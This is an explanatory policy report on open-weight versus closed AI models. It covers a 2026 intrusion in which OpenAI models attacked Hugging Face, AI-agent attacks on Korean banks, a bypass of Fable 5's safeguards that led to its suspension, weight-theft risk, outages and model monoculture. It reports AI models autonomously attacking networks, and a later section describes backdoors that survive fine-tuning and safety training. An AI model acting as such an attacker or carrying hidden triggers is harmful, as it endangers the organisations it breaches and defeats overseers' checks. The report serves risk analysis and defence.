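Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, when an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged it. The company then had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it first sent the logs to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked them because they contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. With its help, they worked out the sequence of events, listed the compromised credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days. Fortune (2026) reported that this use of a Chinese model got even more attention than the attack itself. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had begun containing the intrusion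 with open models before the two companies spoke.

Trusted-access programmes can remedy the problem of blocked requests without open weights. OpenAI runs one for security teams and admitted Hugging Face after the attack. Earlier admission might have prevented the guardrails from blocking the requests. But a provider has to approve each defender in advance, and a small organisation may not think of applying until it needs help.

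The benefit of keeping data in house is harder to get from a hosted model. Because GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's machines, neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. Using a hosted model normally means sending such material to another firm. Hugging Face did not yet know that OpenAI's models had attacked it, so it could have sent the credentials to OpenAI.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run before an attack, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The letter's signatories go further and want defenders to have models comparable to the attackers'. GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the model that broke in, since OpenAI still wrote in late August that open models would "soon" reach comparable capabilities. A weaker model was enough because reading a log is easier than discovering unknown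 flaws.

### What attackers have gained

If OpenAI's forecast is right, anyone will soon be able to download a model with abilities like those used to break into Hugging Face, and no provider will be able to monitor how they use it. OpenAI sells closed models and had just caused a serious breach, so it has some interest in presenting the danger as general. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has compared recent open-weight and closed models on simulated networks that take many steps to break into. OpenAI cites the institute's tests as evidence that models such as the closed GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain long operations.

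Developers' own assessments of open models are patchy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI ran adversarial tests on gpt-oss and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues also point out that the baseline for this comparison changes with each release. Each new model can be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the total increase after ten releases may be large.

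South Korean banks began disclosing breaches at the end of September 2026, and by 14 October the reported total had reached 16 financial firms and about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack easily (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

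Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that CrowdStrike identified the attacker's tools from folders the attacker had left open on the servers. The main tool was ARTEX, an open-source program that directs a language model to find weak points in a network and attack them. It ran mostly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3, a later version of the model that had helped Hugging Face, and asked Claude for help finding places to sell the stolen data.

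The attacks on South Korean banks are not clear evidence against open weights. The attacker's agentic tool, ARTEX, is not itself a model and can also work with ChatGPT or Claude, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* adds that the attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller or a proxy, not by running a private copy. Published weights can make reselling easier, because a reseller can host the model without the developer's monitoring, but people also resell access to closed models. Attackers seem to use whatever works, open or closed. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes another campaign that combined Anthropic's coding tool with DeepSeek against targets in four countries.

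President Lee's remark about unskilled hackers may be true in general, but these breaches don't establish it. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reported that police had not determined whether they were looking for one person or an organised group.

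Shinhan Bank had been using generative AI since June to attack its own systems in search of weaknesses, and Hana's parent group was building an AI security framework, The Korea Times (2026) reported in July. Shinhan still took more than 15 hours to detect its breach, Hana almost 42 and KB Kookmin Bank nearly 68, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. Authorities blamed weak authentication and the storage of more data than the firms needed. Regulators later found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed. A better model might have identified these problems sooner, but staff would still have had to act on its findings.

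South Korean rules also require financial firms to keep internal networks separate from outside ones, and the authorities are considering relaxing these rules so that banks can use AI in their defences. An open-weight model could in principle run inside the separated network. Hugging Face found this advantage in July.

### Which side gains more

Amodei's worry about biology, where defence takes years, applies less well to computer security. Attackers and defenders of software do much of the same work, because both look for flaws, and a defender who finds one first can often remove it with a software update. Defence against a virus involves developing a vaccine, manufacturing it and getting it to people. Anthropic cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as the precedent. A model that speeds up the research does much less to speed up manufacturing and distribution.

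Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best on whole areas of science, such as the biology relevant to weapons. They are unsure that it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two are closely intertwined. If they are right, developers can remove dangerous knowledge most cleanly from biology, where attackers stand to gain most, and would harm defenders most by trying to remove it from computer security. An open model with strong security skills and very little virology might be a reasonable compromise, if filtering still works in large models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a full one. An open release can't offer that, because the full version would have to stay private.

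The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Amodei's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but argues that restrictions won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors and that open models matter for authorised security testing. Both points are sound, but they don't address the worry about unsophisticated attackers, who have no other way to get such capabilities and whom restrictions might stop.

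A fair experiment would compare two realistic situations. In one, attackers and defenders both have full control of the same open model. In the other, defenders have trusted access to a closed model and attackers have only what they can get from the guarded service. The difference in successful break-ins would measure the effect of publishing the weights. Comparing either situation with a world without AI would mostly measure the effect of AI. The defenders should include ordinary organisations, because a typical bank may take weeks to fix a flaw that a specialist team could fix in an hour.

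Investigators could also learn more from real attacks if they recorded which model the attacker used, who hosted it and whether anyone had removed its safeguards. When Hugging Face was attacked, it could not tell at first whether the model behind the attack was hosted or open. To track repairs, hosting sites could publish how many downloads still go to the faulty version a month or a year after a fix appears, though this would miss private copies.

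The mandatory testing that Amodei proposes would answer only part of the question. A test before release can show how much a model helps an attacker, and perhaps how much it helps a skilled defender, but not how many hospitals and banks will install the fixes the defender finds.

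## Closed providers as single points of failure

Hugging Face was able to switch to GLM-5.2 in July because it had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself. Many organisations that rely on a closed model have no substitute ready. The July letter's warning about single points of failure refers to this kind of dependence.

Reliability engineers look for single points of failure by listing the combinations of faults that would bring a system down. Any fault that would do so alone is a single point of failure. Whether an AI provider is one depends on the customer's system. If a company's customer service runs only on Claude, Anthropic is a single point of failure for it, unless the company has tested a second model and can switch to it within minutes, which protects it at least from outages.

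Users soon notice when a provider goes down or withdraws a model. But the service still appears to work when an intruder has broken into the provider's systems, or when the model has become worse or had a flaw all along. A backup is little help in these cases because users don't know they need to switch to it.

### Outages

The Claude API, which other companies' programs use to call Anthropic's models, was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April 2026. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption and poor by the usual standards of business software, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). Anthropic's (2026) status page showed 99.17% for the 90 days to 10 June. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its own APIs between December 2025 and March 2026, or about 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days. By early September, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT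 and Claude downtime* gave 99.5% for Claude's API, 99.94% for OpenAI's and 99.64% for the ChatGPT app, which is just under eight hours of downtime for the app.

The companies compile these figures themselves and average them over many models and customer types, so someone who needs one model at a busy hour may get less reliable service. The figures still show that outages are routine and that some providers have many more than others.

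*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents in the systems that serve language models into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Publishing the weights would prevent none of these failures, and whoever runs an open model has to deal with them too.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic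 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The reasons are still partly disputed. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another account, from a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

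Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later tried the Amazon material on less capable models, and every one it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the single exploit demonstration in the report. The company ran these tests in its own defence, but if the results are right, the order took the model away from its users without stopping anyone from producing the exploit.

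On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, having determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later. Lutnick said publicly that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5 (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (The Indian Express, 2026, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

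Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, after nearly 19 days. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. It came back with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but stopped harmless coding requests more often than the old one had. Anthropic tells users when this happens and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

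Uptime figures don't reflect the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% uptime for its API over the 90 days to 26 August, a period that includes the whole suspension. Fable 5 was suspended for 19 of those days, so it was available for at most 79% of the period. The published figure isn't wrong, because the API was running and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Most customers could switch to one of those models, so the suspension was a downgrade for them, but it was closer to a three-week outage for a user who had just rebuilt a product around Fable 5.

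### Theft and tampering

The US research organisation RAND (2024) published a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale for research secrets.

| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
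| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The rating is plausible, though. The speaker in an undated FAR.AI talk, *Security*, guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. According to Protothema, Anthropic told the newspaper that defending against advanced state-backed threats needs more investment, and OpenAI said that it uses several layers of protection.

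A company at level 3 can probably stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, but probably not a determined intelligence service. A company just below level 3 might not stop even the gang. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and judges eight of them out of reach for most attackers but feasible for the strongest. Developers also can't disconnect their models from the internet, because paying customers need them online. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research secrets at levels 4 and 5 would reshape how a company works and perhaps require government help.

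The lack of any publicly confirmed theft by December 2025 is weak reassurance, because national security experts told RAND's researchers that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. RAND does count at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

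Theft of a model's weights is an unusual single point of failure because the developer's customers may not be affected. It puts at risk the people the developer's safeguards were protecting, since a thief can run the model without them. A developer that keeps its weights private to prevent misuse is relying on never losing a single copy. If a foreign intelligence service steals one, fewer attackers have the model than after an open release, but outside defenders don't have it either.

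The RAND scale covers theft but not tampering, so the reported rating doesn't directly measure protection against an intruder who alters the model a company serves. Customers' data are also at risk. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5's users for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. This helps it catch attackers, but it also puts material from many organisations in one place.

### Changes that nobody notices

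Users soon noticed the flattery in GPT-4o, but a problem with Claude a few months later was subtler. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently worsened Claude's answers since August. Users had reported the problem, but the company's own evaluations had not detected it. Anthropic had not meant to change the model, and its name had stayed the same.

Customers can protect themselves by running a fixed set of test questions every week. How many questions they need depends on the size of the change. If the model normally answers a share $p_1$ correctly and this falls to $p_2$, each run needs about

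$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 questions. A fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800, although reusing the same questions reduces the number somewhat. A change that affects only a subject missing from the list won't show up at all.

Someone who runs a downloaded model needs such tests much less, because the file stays the same until its owner replaces it. But any flaw in the original file also remains until then.

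### Why several providers may fail together

Using several providers is the obvious remedy for outages, and it would work extremely well if their failures were independent. Suppose that three providers are each down 0.5% of the time, which is close to the figure for Claude's API in the summer of 2026. All three are then down together for a fraction

$$0.005^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{-7}$$

of the time. That is about 1.25 times in ten million, or four seconds a year.

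Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from something that hits all three, such as a fault in a data centre they share. This is a common-cause failure, in which several apparently separate systems fail from one shared cause. If $u$ is each provider's downtime and $\beta$ the shared part of it, the three are down together for

$$\beta u + \big((1-\beta)u\big)^3 = 0.0005 + 0.0045^3 \approx 0.0005$$

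of the time. That is 0.05%, or 4.4 hours a year, and about 4,000 times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on the number of providers. With two providers the total would be about 4.6 hours, so the third saves some eleven minutes a year and a fourth would save practically nothing. Having a backup is still worthwhile, since a single provider would be down for 44 hours. But after the second provider, finding one that shares less with the others matters far more than adding another.

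On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had partial outages at the same time. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, OpenAI a routing error, and Grok's developer SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI's routing error lasted 34 minutes, while the other two services were also having trouble. If three providers failed independently and each was down 0.5% of the time, all three would be down together for about one second in 90 days. One striking day of partial outages isn't enough to estimate $\beta$, but it makes it hard to believe that the providers fail independently.

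SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic had agreed in May to rent the entire capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. That could explain why Claude failed along with Grok, though neither company had confirmed it. Some people on X suggested that ChatGPT failed because users of the other two services rushed to it and overloaded it. If so, providers that share no infrastructure can still fail together, because when one fails, its users turn to another as a backup and can overload it.

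Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, also had problems that day, which it blamed on simultaneous faults at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Google reported no general outage of Gemini, so Gemini would have been the better backup. But outsiders can hardly tell which services share infrastructure, according to Notebookcheck, so customers can't choose a second provider on that basis.

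A government can also disrupt several providers at once. In late June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that the department had not treated access to a model as an export before the June order, and the order's reasoning would apply to any American provider. Spreading work over three American companies therefore gives little protection against such restrictions.

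### What a downloaded copy solves

The risk of withdrawal is a strong argument for open weights, because no developer can suspend a model that people have already downloaded. A government can ban its use but must then enforce the ban on each user, whereas one letter to Anthropic was enough to disable Fable 5 worldwide.

Running the copy is harder, because the model needs nearly all of Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file in the memory of specialised chips to answer at a useful speed. The file works out at about four and a half bits per weight, so Moonshot has already compressed it a good deal. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 20 of them, which takes three servers with the usual eight chips each. The newer B300 holds 288 gigabytes, so six chips in one server would be enough, with room left for the text being processed. Such a server costs hundreds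 of thousands of dollars. An organisation with only one also has a new single point of failure, and would need a second server in a different building to remove it.

An organisation could instead store the file and rent chips in an emergency. That might work well after a withdrawal, which leaves time to find chips. It is less likely to work in a sudden outage, when many others may want the same chips.

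Smaller models are much easier to run. Notebookcheck cites Muse Glimmer, a free Meta model that needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, but acknowledges that such models don't match the large services in quality. Even small models need maintenance. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines 705 failures reported by users of open-source models and finds that most came from the software environment, configuration and deployment, not from the models. These reports don't show how often self-hosted models fail, because nobody knows how many were running without trouble.

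Many people use an open model through a hosting company to avoid running it themselves, so they depend on a provider again. The host can go down, receive a government order or quietly switch to a more compressed version of the weights. But if a host fails, another can offer exactly the same model, and the customer's instructions and tests should still work, whereas somebody who moves from Claude to GPT has to check everything again.

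Most downloads of open-weight models come from one site, Hugging Face. If it went down, existing copies would keep running, but people couldn't easily get new ones. An intruder could do more damage by replacing a popular file, because anyone who didn't check its fingerprint against a trusted record could run the altered version unknowingly. The July break-in makes such an attack plausible.

### Self-hosting compared with several closed providers

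| Failure | Several closed providers | Open model through several hosts | Open model on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Shared data centres can take down more than one | Same risk, but switching keeps the same model | Depends on one's own hardware and staff |
| Withdrawal | One government may reach them all | The developer can't withdraw it, but a government can order hosts to stop | The copy keeps working |
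| Compromise | Each provider holds customer data | Each host holds customer data | Data stay in house, where security may be weaker |
| Unnoticed change | Possible at any time | Possible, though customers can compare hosts | The file stays the same, with any flaws it had |

Few organisations can run their own systems as reliably as OpenAI runs its APIs, so if outages are the only concern, self-hosting is a poor replacement for a good closed service, but it works better as a backup. Suppose a customer uses one closed provider that is down 0.5% of the time, and keeps an open model on its own machines that is down 2% of the time for unrelated reasons. Both would be down together 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year, compared with 4.4 hours for the three closed providers that share a tenth of their downtime. The self-hosted model could be down for 10% of the year, more than a month, before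 the two arrangements had equal downtime. It would also have kept working through the June suspension.

The backup has to be good enough for the job, as GLM-5.2 was for Hugging Face, though a much smaller model is enough for sorting email. The signatories are right that open weights can remove a dangerous dependence, but mainly because customers need a usable substitute. That is a reason to have decent open models available, and a much weaker reason to publish the most capable ones. The calculation also assumes that the backup fails independently, which is true of one customer's hardware but less true of the model if thousands of other organisations have chosen the same one.

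## Many products built on one open model

In a monoculture, many systems share one component and so share its flaws. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. If thousands of companies build on the same free base model, the July letter's warning about single points of failure applies to open weights too.

### From Windows to hiring

In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists made this argument about Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity*, a paper published by a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors. Most of the world's desktop computers ran Windows, so an attacker who found one flaw could write a worm that worked on nearly all of them. *CyberInsecurity* suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

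Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a monoculture can do harm even without a failure or an attack. In their model of hiring, two employers each rank applicants using either their own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Each may do better by choosing the algorithm, but when both choose it, the average quality of the people they hire can fall. An employer using its own judgement sometimes spots a good applicant the algorithm ranked too low.

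Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues considered the rejected applicants in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They defined outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. They found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than independent systems would have. Results were mixed for systems that shared a base model, and depended on how the developers had adapted it.

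### What sharing a model changes

Suppose 100 products each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw. The expected number of flawed products is one whether the flaws are independent or all come from a shared base model, but the spread around that average is very different.

| | Independent flaws | Shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed products | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no product is flawed | 37% | 99% |
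| Chance that five or more are flawed | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are flawed | Practically zero ($10^{-200}$) | 1% |

Sharing one model gives the better result most of the time. It is worse overall only if 100 simultaneous failures do more than 100 times the harm of one, which they often would. When only one bank's system fails, its customers can use another bank, and security specialists can concentrate on a single victim. An attacker also has more reason to spend a year looking for a flaw that gives access to 100 systems. But if the products are unrelated tools for sorting email, failing together may be no worse than failing separately.

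A shared model may also get more scrutiny. If that halves the chance of a flaw, the expected number of flawed products falls from 1 to 0.5, but all 100 would still fail together if the model did have a flaw.

Real products fall between the two columns. If a share $s$ of $n$ products use one base model, and a flaw in it passes to a fraction $r$ of them, then about

$$n \times s \times r$$

products fail together. With 100 products, $s = 0.69$ and $r = 0.5$, that is about 35. Download sites provide rough evidence about $s$, while much less is known about $r$.

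### How concentrated open models are

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, mostly through Hugging Face. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, American ones 723 million and European ones 163 million. Most of the Chinese total came from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

| What Lambert and Brand counted | Largest share | Second of the families named |
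|---|---|---|
| All downloads to March 2026 | Qwen, 46% | Llama, 23% |
| New derivative models, February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | Llama, 11% |
| Text processed by open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek, 31% | Xiaomi, 27% |

The 69% figure is the most relevant here because it covers models that people made from other models. Two of February's new derivatives picked at random would have had about an even chance of coming from the same family ($0.69^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 0.49$). Qwen's share had been 1% in January 2024.

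Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%. That is lower than the 56% in Lambert and Brand's data, partly because it covers all kinds of models and a different period. The 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of those on the site, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, and its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448. Alibaba's figure is over 300,000, according to Fortune, so the total depends a good deal on the source and counting method.

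None of these figures measures the number of products in use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's file as a download, and automated software tests may fetch the same small model repeatedly. A bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers counts as one download. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, gives a better idea of use, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi were the leading developers there.

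Qwen is also a family of more than 460 models of different sizes and generations. They probably share some training data, but a flaw in one is not necessarily in the others, so 69% is too high a value of $s$ for most flaws.

### One ancestry under several brands

Counting brands can understate how much models have in common. Nvidia, which led the July letter, releases the Nemotron family of open models. Using public documentation, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Models don't have passports* that 27 of the 46 Nemotron models in one catalogue started from Qwen's weights, ten from Nvidia's own and nine from Meta's Llama.

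The researchers, from Cisco and the company VAIL, then tested whether this ancestry was still detectable after Nvidia's further training. Cisco's method compares the models' weights. VAIL's method runs each model on fixed inputs and compares the responses. For every Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in the catalogue and calculated what share were Qwen models.

| Starting weights | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
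|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Whole catalogue, for comparison | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. The models with Nvidia's own weights resembled Qwen more in behaviour than in weights, perhaps because Nvidia used Qwen-generated text in some of its training. Chang and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as differences between the two catalogues.

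These are averages, and individual models varied widely. On the behavioural test, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for models built on Qwen's weights and from 1% to 38% for those built on Nvidia's. The result is good evidence that ancestry leaves traces, but because the ranges overlap, it doesn't show that one such score can identify a particular model's parent. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't show that any flaw passed from Qwen to Nemotron.

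A model's ancestry matters most after someone finds a serious flaw in its base model. Cisco points out that companies would then need to know which derivatives to review, and that a list of suppliers could miss some of them. For example, a company that had banned Qwen but approved Nvidia might still be running an Nvidia model trained further from Qwen's weights. Nvidia documents this, and Cisco recommends that all developers publish a bill of materials for each model.

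### The congressional report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. During their seven-month inquiry, they asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the investigators also read the companies' internal evaluations, received classified briefings, and consulted AI developers, security executives, federal agencies and academics. A sample of three companies can show why a firm might choose a Chinese model but not how many firms do, and the chairmen acknowledge that much of this use is hard to track.

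Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash had approved and deployed several Chinese model families, Yeni Şafak reported. Anysphere, Cursor's parent company, built a coding model called Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anysphere disclosed this only after the release. Composer 2's first users therefore could not have known from the company that they shared a base model with everyone else building on Kimi.

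The companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text when customers use them through a service, but the committees did not work out what it costs companies to run open models themselves.

The chairmen compare these models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models could be even harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them and put them into other products without disclosing their origin. Replacing them can take months. The terms may also change. Some new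 Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The argument about tracing is convincing, and Composer 2 is a good example. The argument about dependence is weaker, because new restrictions would mostly affect later models. American companies depend on Chinese developers for the next improvement much more than for the copies they already have.

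Cursor may soon show how hard it is to replace a model. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Cursor has an alternative that most companies don't, because SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops the Grok models.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want Congress and the government to:

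- ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them
- find out which models are in use, and share information about threats
- penalise developers who extract capabilities from American models illicitly
- support American open-weight models with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training.

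Uren welcomes the last of these but finds the report "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks of using Chinese models. The chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models, and Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system. Uren's criticism of what the chairmen have published is fair. The report also has a classified annex, which might be more specific, but the public can't assess it.

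Products built on models from the same country do not necessarily share a base model. Airbnb used Qwen, while Anysphere, which makes Cursor, used Kimi. Separate companies develop the two models, so a flaw in Qwen's weights would not automatically have reached Cursor. An order from the Chinese government could still affect later models from both companies. If most American firms moved to one subsidised American model, they would again have a monoculture, though with a developer that the US government trusts more. Geer's limit of one half would address that risk more directly than a ban based on nationality.

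### How far flaws pass to derivatives

Fine-tuning mostly changes the behaviors that its training examples involve. If a bank fine-tunes a model on loan documents, nothing in those documents would correct a mistake the model makes about drug doses. Many flaws are therefore likely to survive fine-tuning unless someone tries to remove them, and several experiments support this.

Companies often make image-recognition systems by adapting a large public model. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Bolun Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker could work out which public model a private system came from and use that model to prepare images that fooled the private system. The attack worked best when the company had left most of the public model's layers unchanged. Language models differ in many ways, but their developers also often adapt only a small part of a large public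 model.

In other experiments, researchers planted flaws on purpose. Keita Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker could alter a language model's weights so that hidden behaviour survived a victim's fine-tuning. Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that such behaviour could also survive training meant to make a model safe. Chang and colleagues cite both studies but caution that they don't show that every trait survives every change. An accidental flaw might fade more easily than these planted ones, since Kurita's team designed theirs to last.

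Ordinary further training can also break safeguards, as O'Brien and colleagues found with one they tested. Many derivatives of a well-protected base model could therefore become unsafe in the same way, even if the base model had no flaw.

Hostile text that breaks an open model sometimes also works on closed models that don't share its weights, as the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed. Models derived from the open one are probably easier targets, because an attacker can practise on their exact base model, but success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another.

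Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more widely whether different models make different mistakes. Their data covered more than 350 models across two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only 33% of the time.

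Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more correlated errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers and architectures. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is mistaken, because two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Errors on a multiple-choice test are also not security flaws. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that two good models will fail independently because they have different weights. The formula above counts only products with the same base model, so it may miss failures shared by products with different ones.

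### Whether closed models would be more diverse

Defenders of open weights can reply that derivatives don't have to behave like the model they are built on. The AI company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refuses to answer some politically sensitive questions or gives distorted answers. The new model acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, whereas DeepSeek's model had claimed there was no evidence of detention camps, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT benefits from this result because it sells models trained in this way, though it doesn't use Chinese models to make them.

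The CTGT experiment is weak evidence about most derivatives, because training on another model's answers doesn't copy its weights. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen's own weights, which makes their experiment better evidence, and they still removed much of the censorship. But they knew which flaw they wanted to fix, and a company can't deliberately train away one it doesn't know about.

A second reply, which the letter on Microsoft's site makes in general terms, is that open models increase competition, and there is good evidence for this. Since late 2023, Mistral, Llama and Qwen have each been the most popular base for new derivatives at some point. Xiaomi released an open model in December 2025, and by January it was processing 27% of the open-model text on OpenRouter. Without open models, many of these users would presumably depend on a few closed providers.

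A new leading model doesn't replace the products already built on the old one, though, and some models that appear to compete were adapted from the same earlier model. The Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. That includes versions that were only compressed or converted for particular chips, so it doesn't mean that most new American research starts from Chinese weights.

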